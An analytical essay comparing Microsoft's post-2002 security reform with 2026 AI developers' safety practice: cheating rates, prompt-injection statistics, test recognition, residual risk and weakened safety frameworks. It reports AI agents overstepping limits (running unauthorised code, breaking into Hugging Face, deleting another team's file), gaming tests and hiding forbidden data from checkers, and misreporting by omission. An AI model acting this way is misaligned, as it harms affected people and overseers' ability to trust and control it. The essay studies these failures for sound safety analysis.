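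Wolf and colleagues considered a deliberate attacker, but a model can also encounter misleading text during a long task without one. In July, one of OpenAI's agents hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then ran it after another agent posted a message telling it to go ahead. The theorem does not predict how often this will happen by accident, but it suggests that a model's good behaviour at the start of a task is weak evidence of how it will behave after reading thousands of messages from other agents.

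### Software flaws come back too

A defender of the comparison with Microsoft could reply that software security has never been as simple as fixing a single buffer. Microsoft kept finding overflows long after the stand-down. InfoQ's *memcpy() Is Going to Be Banned* (2009) lists security updates from 2003 to 2005 that fixed flaws involving `memcpy`, in products from Outlook Express to the Windows help system. Yet in 2009, five years after making the SDL compulsory, Microsoft was still only preparing to ban the function.

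The list of flaws has continued to grow. In their February 2025 alert, more than 23 years after Code Red, CISA and the FBI highlighted six recent overflows, two of them in Windows. Michael Howard never expected tools alone to solve the problem, and in a passage quoted in Microsoft's *Security tools will not make your software secure*, he wrote that they could not replace a knowledgeable workforce.

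This reply is right about the standard AI developers should have to meet. Microsoft's reform was worthwhile although it never eliminated security flaws, so it would be unfair to dismiss an AI developer's process because some misbehaviour remains. Software patches can also break other features, and some flaws, as with Windows 95, lie in the overall design rather than in a single line of code. Those flaws are closer to learned behaviour, and Microsoft dealt with them by replacing the design.

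Software flaws and bad model behaviour can recur for different reasons. A new overflow in Windows usually means that somebody wrote another unsafe line or that nobody had found an old one. The lines that engineers have already corrected stay correct unless somebody changes them, and a test can check for that. When a model's bad behaviour returns after retraining, the original fault may have remained undetected because the tests did not include the cue that triggers it.

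Software engineers can also guard later products against a known flaw. When Microsoft banned a function, the rule applied to every later product, and a program written entirely in a memory-safe language avoids most overflows from the start. AI developers can reuse tests, repaired tasks and training methods, but they cannot copy a correction from one model's weights into a new model trained from scratch, so they have to test again whether the new model cheats.

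## How far learned misbehaviour can be reduced and measured

Further training can make a known kind of misbehaviour much rarer. In independent tests published in December 2026, OpenAI's best model cheated in fewer than 1% of its runs. But even a test that finds no failures can show only that they are uncommon. AI developers can also build defences to limit the damage from failures they miss, as Microsoft did because it could not show that Windows was free of flaws.

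### Training against known failures

In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research trained two OpenAI models to consider written rules against covert actions before acting. A covert action is one the model hides from the people it works for, such as failing a test on purpose. Covert actions became about thirty times rarer in the tests but did not stop. The trained models also mentioned more often that somebody might be testing them, so part of the improvement may not carry over to ordinary use.

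*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes an attempt to reduce ten kinds of failure, including deception, prompt injection and reward hacking. The three worked in a fellowship programme run by Anthropic and had AI agents do most of the research. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, applied it for about half an hour to an open-weight model with 2 to 7 billion parameters, and sent the result to a separate program for scoring. The agents could read one another's results before trying again. They could not copy answers from a stronger model, so any improvement had to come from the method.

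The score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

closed = (s − b) / (1 − b)

Training can be measured by how much of the gap it closes between a model's original score and a perfect score. For example, a model that gave honest answers 40% of the time and now gives them 91% of the time has closed 85% of the gap. Anthropic reports that agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, while methods that human researchers proposed closed 20%. The comparison favours the agents because they tried about 150 methods per failure, while the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing the results. Other failures were harder to reduce. On sycophancy, which means agreeing with users when they are wrong, two later runs with the full set-up closed only 23% and 29% of the gap.

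For all ten failures, the highest-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The improvement carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger and, in nearly every case, to conversations in which another AI model invented new situations to provoke the behaviour. This is good evidence that training can do more than teach a model to pass particular tests. However, the improvement did not generalise when the agents worked against only one benchmark instead of several different ones at once.

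The training made the models worse at following instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 percentage points in five of them. Training against reward hacking also lowered scores on school mathematics problems by 10 points. Each loss was within the model's margin of error, but instruction-following is unlikely to have declined in all ten cases by chance. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that clearly damaged a model's general abilities, but their check could detect only losses of more than about 11 to 13 points.

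A similar approach worked on a much larger model. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours finding training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. After training on about 2,400 examples, that version scored 65% on alignment, against 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. A developer can therefore get most of the benefit with relatively little effort, but even the full training left the model well short of a perfect score.

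Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks. This is the most important gap for a frontier developer, because OpenAI's models had earned rewards for cheating during such training. The agents used by Chen and colleagues also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent scored the same model again in the hope of getting a better result by chance, but some agents tried to disguise forbidden training data from the program that checked their plans. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that handing alignment research to AI agents could produce dangerously misleading safety cases even if the agents are not trying to sabotage it. That danger is smaller for failures that existing benchmarks can measure, and Chen and colleagues worked only on failures of that kind.

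An easier remedy is to tell the model not to cheat. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions. The strictest set listed the forbidden tricks and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. Cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more when told not to. The cheating also shifted from searching the web for answers to probing the test system itself. Instructions reduced cheating in most models, but a company would have to check that they did not increase it in its own model.

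### Why some developers' models cheat far more than others

The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on 1 December 2026 to compare how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks. The test has 25 scenarios and repeats each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Cheating includes tampering with the scoring and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion.

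| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | Various | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX | 50.9% |
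| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The open-weight group includes models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the same results.

All these companies train their models in broadly similar ways, so if reinforcement learning made cheating unavoidable, their models' cheating rates should be closer together. Some of the most capable models cheated least, so a model doesn't have to cheat more to be more capable. Rates also differ greatly between models from the same company. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less than a third as often as Claude Opus 5, and Gemini 4 Neon about an eighth as often as Gemini 3.8 Flash, though Flash models are smaller and cheaper, which may explain part of that difference.

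AISI, the UK government's testing body, reached a similar view after testing five models from OpenAI and Anthropic on hacking tasks in July. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese news report on the tests, says AISI thinks cheating depends heavily on how a developer trains a model, including its alignment training, and not only on the model's abilities. A developer whose model cheats in half of its runs has therefore either not looked for the problem or not done enough about it. In that respect, such a developer resembles the Microsoft product groups that resisted fixing flaws before 2002.

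The ranking is less reliable near the top. Claude Opus 5.5's true rate could be from 1.2% to 7.8%, as Faisal notes, so small differences between the leading models mean little. Gray Swan funds its own public tests and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it also sells private tests to developers, and one of its founders, Zico Kolter, joined OpenAI's board in 2024. These ties to developers are a reason for a second tester to repeat the work, although neither bias nor chance is likely to explain a gap between 0.8% and 62.8%.

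A low rate on one set of tasks is also weak evidence of a low rate on another. AISI found that GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the Hugging Face break-in, tried to cheat in 12.6% of its hacking tests. GPT-6.2 Sol's 1.1% comes from ordinary tasks, so comparing the two rates does not show how much OpenAI's models improved in between.

### Prompt injection and persistent attackers

The success rate of prompt injection depends on how many times the attacker can try. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it reported that attackers succeeded in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten, and 63.0% with 100.

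If every attempt had the same independent 4.7% chance of success, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed about 99% of the time. The real figure was much lower because nearly everything the attackers tried failed in some situations. This is encouraging because a developer can study what made those situations safer. But an attacker does not need to succeed against every target, and software can make 100 attempts very quickly.

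More recent results still vary widely. In a public competition Gray Swan held in November 2026, 4,508 people tried to make 26 models break their rules. About 2.8% of their 5.7 million attempts worked, and roughly a quarter of the people succeeded at least once. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% against OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. On Gray Swan's separate benchmark for prompt injection, Faisal reports that 94.3% of attacks on Nemotron succeeded, apparently within 15 attempts.

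Google's newest models were among the best at resisting prompt injection, but they cheated more than those from OpenAI and Anthropic. A customer therefore cannot judge a model by a single safety score. A bank whose agent reads mail from strangers and a software company whose agent works only with the company's own code might reasonably choose different models.

### What ten thousand clean trials prove

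Suppose a model fails at an unknown rate p, and each trial is independent of the others. The chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still plausible after a clean test, statisticians usually look for the p that would give such a result only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, the solution is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A tester who sees no failures in n trials can therefore be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/n.

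After 10,000 trials without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.03%, which allows up to 300,000 failures in a billion uses. If each of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users in October 2025 had used it once a week, they would have reached a billion uses in nine days.

The calculation also assumes that the tester notices every failure. If a monitor catches only half, the limit doubles to 0.06%. AISI treats its cheating rates as lower bounds because its monitor may miss cases, and NIST gives a similar warning about its counts. Kouremetis notes that NIST had found cheating in 0.3% of the records from one hacking benchmark. In his tests without special instructions, models passed about 15% of all tasks by cheating. Newer models and different tasks may account for some of that gap, but the gap still shows that an early audit can guarantee little.

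Asking models about their misbehaviour is not a good way to measure it. When AISI asked models about their cheating afterwards, the models described it as wrong less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

Independence is even harder to ensure when agents work together. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents built on six frontier models. Agents that rarely cheated alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing that a teammate's cheat had been accepted. When an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

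This can make a large test much less informative than it appears. Suppose 10,000 clean trials come from 100 teams of 100 agents, and one agent's cheating would have spread to its whole team. The tester then has only about 100 independent observations, so the limit is 3% instead of 0.03%. The agents that attacked Hugging Face shared a message board, so tests of one agent at a time could have badly underestimated the danger.

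### When a model recognises a test

A test that finds no misbehaviour can also mislead if the model behaves better in tests than in use. Testers have often found statements in models' written reasoning that a situation looks artificial, but a model may recognise a test without writing anything about it.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed a way to look for this. One copy of a model describes a piece of its internal activity in words, and a second copy tries to reconstruct the activity from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the reconstruction is close to the original, so the description must carry information about the activity. However, nothing in training directly rewards the description for being true.

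Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the researchers used this tool to find cases in which the model treated a situation as a test without saying so. They confirmed their findings with other methods. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a blog post about the research, reports signs of this behaviour on 26% of the problems in a standard coding benchmark, but in under 1% of real conversations.

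How much this distorts a result depends on which tests the model recognises. Suppose a model never cheats when it recognises a test. If it recognises 26% of the problems, and these are no easier to cheat on than the rest, testers will measure about three-quarters of the true cheating rate, which is a tolerable error. But if it recognises mainly the problems that are easy to cheat on, which may also look the most artificial, the measured rate could be close to zero however often the model cheats in real use.

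Reading a model's internal activity might therefore correct what tests get wrong, and Anthropic's interpretability team now gives this kind of work priority. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced on 3 December that the team had moved away from trying to explain models completely, component by component, because this had proved difficult. It is now concentrating on research that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months. Translating internal activity into text has gone better, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, though Lindsey cautions that they are not yet reliable enough to be a main line of defence. Smith and colleagues had described a similar change by Google DeepMind's team a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

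The work is urgent partly because developers have relied on reading the reasoning a model writes down before it acts, and this evidence is weakening. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. For now, the new tools may do little more than make up for this loss. They are already useful after an incident, when investigators know what the model did and want to find out why.

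### How Microsoft limited the damage from unknown flaws

Microsoft also had to protect Windows against flaws it had not found. In March 2003 it patched a serious buffer overflow in a central Windows library. Attackers were already using the flaw to break into Windows 2000 web servers. Windows Server 2003, which was about to go on sale, was not vulnerable because engineers had made the code safer during the stand-down.

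It would probably have survived even if they had missed the flaw. Unlike Windows 2000, it left the web server off by default, along with the feature that the attack used. The server also rejected web addresses of the length the attack required. If an attacker had got past all this, a compiler check would probably have stopped the program. An attacker who defeated that check would have gained only the powers of a restricted account.

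Later defences depended openly on probability. From 2007, Windows Vista loaded system code at one of 256 positions, chosen at random each time the computer started. An attacker who needed to know the position had about a 1 in 256 chance of guessing it, and a wrong guess usually crashed the program. The flaw remained, but attackers could no longer count on using it. So the software industry, too, has long accepted some risk it could not remove. Microsoft's engineers could calculate the chance of a correct guess from the design, however, whereas an AI developer has to estimate a model's failure rate from tests.

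For AI, the equivalent defences are the isolation, narrow permissions and human approval that stop a model's mistake from doing harm. They multiply the benefit of better training. Suppose real use resembles Gray Swan's tests and such barriers stop 99% of the harm from cheating, a figure invented for illustration. In a billion tasks, a model that cheats 0.8% of the time would do harm 80,000 times, and one that cheats 62.8% of the time would do so more than six million times. A developer that improved only its barriers or only its training would miss most of this benefit. The two effects would not multiply if the tendency to cheat made a model look for ways round the barriers, as some of OpenAI's models did.

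Anthropic disclosed three break-ins in July 2026, and AISI reported in August that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during a test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to a failure of operational security and to two faults in the models, which were motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic knew these faults remained and had described them publicly in system cards, but the models were running without their usual safeguards against hacking, and the barriers around the tests were too weak to contain them.

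### Managing the risk that remains

Developers can manage residual risk instead of removing flaws when each failure does limited damage and somebody can notice and reverse it. If an agent deletes a file that has a backup, or writes code that another program will check, customers can tolerate a low failure rate, as they do with bugs. A developer could then set a maximum failure rate in advance, measure each model's rate with private tests that change often, and hold back any model that exceeds the maximum. OpenAI's process lacks such a pass mark for behaviour. A limit of 5% on Gray Swan's test would be realistic, since at least six of the 20 models are already below it. Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash have rates more than ten times that limit.

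The same approach does not work for failures that could kill many people or that nobody could undo. Testing cannot show that such failures are rare enough, because even 10,000 trials without a failure are consistent with 300,000 failures in a billion uses. A developer would need barriers that hold however the model behaves. If it could not build them, it would have to withhold the dangerous ability or not train the model at all.

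More failures may fall into this second group as models improve. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger called most current models "pretty well aligned" but was very worried about future ones. According to The Decoder, AISI warns that cheating could do more harm even if its rate stays the same, because more capable models may find methods that are more damaging and harder to detect. If the average failure becomes ten times as harmful, a developer must make failures ten times rarer to keep the expected harm the same. Confirming that would take ten times as many clean trials.

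## What keeps a safety commitment in force after the crisis

Microsoft kept its 2002 promise by giving a central security team a say in every release, then let that arrangement weaken. In 2024 a US government board found that the company's security culture needed an overhaul, and Microsoft promised again to put security first. OpenAI and Anthropic each loosened an important safety rule much sooner, within two and a half years of writing it.

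### How Microsoft made security routine

Gates's memo worked at first because it came from Gates. Budd recalled in BetaNews that staff treated such memos as rare pronouncements from the top. Before the memo, Microsoft's security response team sometimes agreed more with outside researchers than with its own colleagues. Afterwards, it could stand up to people whose main concern was revenue. But a chairman's attention shifts to other things, and Gates stopped working full-time at Microsoft in 2008.

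The SDL gave security staff powers that did not depend on Gates. From July 2004 it covered products that handled personal data, connected to the internet or would be used by businesses. A central team wrote the rules, chose the tools and trained the engineers, who had to take a security course every year. It also assigned each product an adviser early on, so the final reviewer already knew the work. A senior executive who overruled the adviser had to accept the risk and was then personally responsible for it.

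Microsoft also continued to give up features for security. After the Blaster worm of 2003, it moved many developers from Windows Vista to Windows XP Service Pack 2, a free update that turned on a firewall by default. Vista was the first desktop Windows to go through the whole Security Development Lifecycle. By Microsoft's count, Vista had 66 publicly known vulnerabilities in its first year, compared with 119 in XP's first year. Microsoft did not routinely publish its final security reviews, so outsiders could not tell how often the security team had refused to approve a product.

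### The decline and the second promise

In September 2014, during a programme of up to 18,000 job cuts, Microsoft broke up the Trustworthy Computing group. Many of its engineers joined the division that ran the cloud business, and its policy and privacy staff joined the legal department. Scott Charney, who led the group, wrote that he had designed the change himself and that it did not weaken the company's commitment. Security staff inside a product division can influence decisions early, but they report to an executive who also has to sell the product, as Budd's team did before 2002.

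In 2023 hackers linked to China read the email of more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary, at 22 organisations. They had obtained a key Microsoft used to sign the digital passes that let people into their accounts. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and should have retired it, but the company replaced such keys by hand and had stopped doing so in 2021 after the procedure caused an outage. The State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did, using activity logs that cost customers extra.

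The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and industry experts that investigated major incidents for the US government, reported in April 2024 that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion. It called the company's security culture "inadequate" and criticised Microsoft for leaving an inaccurate explanation of the theft uncorrected for months. The board quoted Gates's memo and found that Microsoft had drifted from it. It advised Microsoft's leaders to consider putting off new cloud features until security had substantially improved, which would have been a second stand-down.

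There is no proof that the 2014 break-up caused these failures nine years later. The SDL was still compulsory, but it mainly governs how engineers build software, and Microsoft had mishandled the key while running an online service. A commitment can therefore lapse without anyone repealing it if the company's greatest risks move to work that the rules cover poorly. OpenAI had a similar gap before the Hugging Face break-in. It says it was monitoring the work it considered riskiest, such as its main reinforcement learning runs, but not every test and training run that used tools.

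Microsoft had announced a security programme, the Secure Future Initiative, in November 2023. Later that month, Russian hackers began an attack that reached senior executives' email through an old test account without two-step sign-in. In May 2024, a month after the board's report, chief executive Satya Nadella gave staff almost the same instruction Gates had given 22 years earlier. When security conflicted with another priority, Nadella told them, "your answer is clear: Do security." He added that this might mean delaying features or ending support for older systems.

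Nadella's instruction came with stronger enforcement than Gates's memo. Part of senior executives' pay now depends on security, and every employee's performance review covers it. Nadella asked for a smaller bonus for the year to June 2024 because of the security failures, and received $5.2 million, about half of what the formula would have given. His total pay still rose 63%, to $79.1 million.

In September 2024 Microsoft said the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers were working on the initiative. The following April it reported that five of its 28 objectives were nearly complete and 11 were well advanced. By November 2025 it had extended phishing-resistant sign-in to 99.6% of its employees and devices. These figures come from Microsoft and measure work done rather than attacks prevented. In July 2025 attackers broke into hundreds of SharePoint document servers after Microsoft's first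 patch for a flaw proved incomplete. The review board could not investigate because the Department of Homeland Security had dismissed its members that January.

### How OpenAI changed its framework

OpenAI's original Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, let the company release a model only if its risk was "medium" or lower. Fortune (2025) reported that under the April 2025 version, OpenAI would consider releasing a "high risk" model with suitable safeguards, and even a "critical risk" one if a rival had already released something similar. The clause about rivals matters more than the change for high-risk models, which is smaller than it sounds because the old limit also applied to the risk left after safeguards.

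Under that clause, OpenAI may "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require" after a rival carelessly releases a dangerous system, as long as it announces the change and stays stricter than the rival. OpenAI must also rigorously confirm what the rival has done and judge that adjusting would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. OpenAI reasons that a careless release would raise the danger for everyone and limit what its own safeguards could achieve.

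This reasoning is fairly sound for misuse. If criminals can already get a hacking tool from a careless developer, OpenAI prevents less harm by refusing to provide one. The reasoning does not work for loss of control, because a model that escapes from OpenAI adds to the harm regardless of what OpenAI's rivals have released. Yet the clause covers all the framework's main risks, including AI that improves itself.

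The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* complains instead that the safeguards required for "High" models are too vague to check. They must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but the framework does not specify how much assurance is enough, so a company using it may seldom need an exception.

The 2025 version of OpenAI's framework required the company to "halt further development" of a model at Critical, the highest level, until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI also expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. But when the company could not rule out on 7 August 2026 that Astra had reached it, OpenAI let work that met its new security controls continue, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

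Eleven days later OpenAI wrote that it would "evolve" the framework to bring together the safeguards for training and release and to reflect what future models could do. Axios described this as a rewrite of a document that mostly dated from 2023. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and released the model two days later, as its *Safety overview* (2026) announced. On 28 September OpenAI was still working on a framework for the safety documentation it wanted before training runs.

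OpenAI could reasonably argue that its new controls were the Critical standard the framework demanded. The rewritten framework may also be stricter, since the old one contained little about training. But OpenAI was still deciding what the highest level required after a model had reached it, and it judged the result itself. Microsoft's product teams, by contrast, had to accept their security standard at the start of a project.

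OpenAI may also have repeated Microsoft's reorganisation of 2014. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July. OpenAI denied this, saying that the leaders for biological and chemical risks, hacking and AI self-improvement all reported to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. Constantin notes that nobody disputes that the work was divided among senior staff in existing teams. If Jain can overrule product managers, the change may do little harm.

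### How Anthropic changed its policy

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" (quoted in PC Gamer) if its safety procedures could not keep up. But later versions allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection.

Anthropic made smaller changes first. In October 2024 it admitted to several minor lapses in following the policy, including finishing a set of tests three days late (Anthropic 2026). It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six, explaining that rushing had made the tests worse. In May 2025, eight days before it first applied stricter safeguards to a model, it stopped requiring its security to prevent theft by sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that few employees could steal a model,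 so they hardly affected the risk. Both explanations are plausible, but the changes also made the policy easier to follow.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the whole policy and dropped the promise to pause. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, call this its most significant update yet. Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons:

- Tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but longer laboratory trials ended only after more powerful models had appeared.
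- Governments had moved slowly on AI safety and had turned towards competitiveness.
- One company might be unable to meet the highest requirements alone. The research organisation RAND described its top level of security for model weights as "currently not possible".

Firstpost reported that the company also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider. The policy warns that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

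The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force since July promises a delay in two situations, both involving models that could replace Anthropic's researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress. Anthropic will delay if it clearly leads in building such a model and cannot yet make a strong case that it has contained the catastrophic risk. It will also delay if every competitor with such a model can make that case and Anthropic's own protections are weaker. Otherwise, it "would strongly consider pausing".

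A delay would hurt Anthropic least in these situations, because it either has time to spare or faces rivals that are also being careful. They probably leave out the most likely case, a close race against at least one careless developer. Anthropic is right that pausing alone might let that developer take the lead. But as with OpenAI's clause, a rival's carelessness does not make Anthropic's own model less likely to escape.

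In return, the public gets more information. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, and it did so in February and August. It also publishes safety goals, which it grades itself and does not treat as hard commitments. One goal was to be at least as good at bypassing its own biological weapons filters as all the outside hackers in its bug bounty combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met this goal in October, almost three months early. The company also plans a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

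Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many close observers believe Anthropic broke its word, and that some concluded no developer's safety commitments are worth anything. That conclusion goes too far, because Anthropic activated part of the policy in November, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). But a company that withdraws a promise before it becomes expensive gives little assurance that it will keep the next one. Microsoft's SDL lasted longer partly because following it never meant losing the market to a rival.

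### Whether dissenting staff should stay

When a company can rewrite its own rules, keeping a safety commitment in force depends heavily on employees who are willing to object. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026) describes a surge of public attention to the danger. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10% but considered current models low-risk.

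By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary. It had just paused training, but that did not resolve Robinson's complaint about culture. On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published an essay titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*.

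Resignations have changed OpenAI before. Jan Leike, who co-led its team on controlling future AI, left in May 2024, saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Journalists then revealed that departing staff had to sign agreements not to criticise the company. Within two weeks of Leike's departure, OpenAI began releasing former employees from those agreements and set up a board safety committee. It also dissolved his team, so his departure led to more safety oversight by the board but less among staff.

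Employees who stay and complain often achieve little. Some OpenAI staff warned executives about poor monitoring months before the Hugging Face break-in. ProPublica reported in 2024 that Andrew Harris, an engineer at Microsoft, had spent years warning about a weakness in a sign-in product. Harris left in August 2020, and that December the public learned that Russian hackers had exploited the weakness in a major attack on the US government.

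Hirschman, the economist who distinguished exit from voice, warned that the people who care most about quality tend to leave first, so the organisation loses its most determined critics. Somebody will still have to write OpenAI's next safety report and decide whether to stop a run when an alert arrives. If only the most worried employees follow Bengio's advice to leave, their replacements will probably be slower to object. The advice makes more sense if so many leave that the company has to slow down because experienced researchers are scarce.

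A few resignations by well-informed employees probably strengthen enforcement, because the public and the board learn what insiders know, but a steady loss of safety staff probably weakens it. The case for staying would be stronger if employees had formal power, as Microsoft's security advisers did when they refused to approve a product.

Anthropic's staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously. The company promises to protect those who do, and the board hears about the reports every quarter. At least 200 employees see the full Risk Reports, but these employees cannot stop a training run. Executives and the Responsible Scaling Officer have that authority. The officer approves decisions based on the risk assessments, interprets the policy and, with the chief executive, proposes changes to it.

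### Tests that outsiders can apply

About a week after Gates's memo, the security specialists Bruce Schneier and Adam Shostack proposed ways to tell whether Microsoft meant it. Schneier on Security's *Results, Not Resolutions* (2002) sets out seven areas for change. Its recommendations are meant to be ones that anyone can measure independently, so press releases would not count as evidence. The table adapts each area to AI developers.

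| Microsoft in 2002 | An AI developer | Can outsiders check today? |
|---|---|---|
| Keep data separate from commands | Agents ignore instructions hidden in what they read | Yes, by attacking the product |
| Install the fewest features by default | Agents get no access to email, files or the web until the user grants it | Yes, for products on sale |
| Let customers install services separately | Dangerous abilities, such as hacking, go only to vetted customers | Mostly, by testing the ordinary version |
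| Build software that survives a failure | Barriers hold when a model misbehaves in training | Only if the developer admits them |
| Keep records that users can inspect | Agents leave a full record of their actions | Yes for customers, no for training |
| Publish designs a year before using them | The developer publishes its pass marks before training starts | Yes, by comparing dates |
| Reward outside researchers and set up an independent body to judge flaws | The developer pays for reports of misbehaviour and lets independent assessors publish | Partly, because the developer controls access |

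Outsiders can check most of what a developer sells but little of what happens in its laboratories, where the escapes of 2026 began. The assessors that OpenAI admitted in November may narrow this gap. Outsiders need no access to check whether a developer published its limits early. OpenAI would fail that test for behaviour because it has published no limit on how often a model may misbehave. A developer could publish its limits a few weeks before each run, though a year's notice would be unrealistic when new models appear every two months.

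The original tests were not perfect. Schneier and Shostack wanted Microsoft to drop automatic updates until it could deliver them securely, yet automatic updates later became one of the best protections for ordinary users. Microsoft was also slow to meet some sensible demands. For example, it did not offer outside researchers cash bounties until 2013. So a developer could fail one or two of the adapted tests and still be serious about safety.

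Another test, suggested by Microsoft's later history, is whether a company's rules have weakened since it announced them. Anthropic makes this easy to check. On 2 December 2026, it still listed older versions of its policy beside the current one, with the changes marked (Anthropic, 2026). Some changes had tightened the policy. In April, for example, Anthropic let the Long-Term Benefit Trust demand an outside review of a Risk Report.

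Executives' pay is another useful sign. Schneier and Shostack quoted an Associated Press report that Microsoft would tie engineers' raises and bonuses to the security of their products, which they thought was the best way to change a company's culture. Outsiders could not easily verify in 2002 whether Microsoft did this. As a listed company, Anthropic will have to disclose how it pays its top executives, so investors will be able to see whether missing a safety goal reduces executives' pay.
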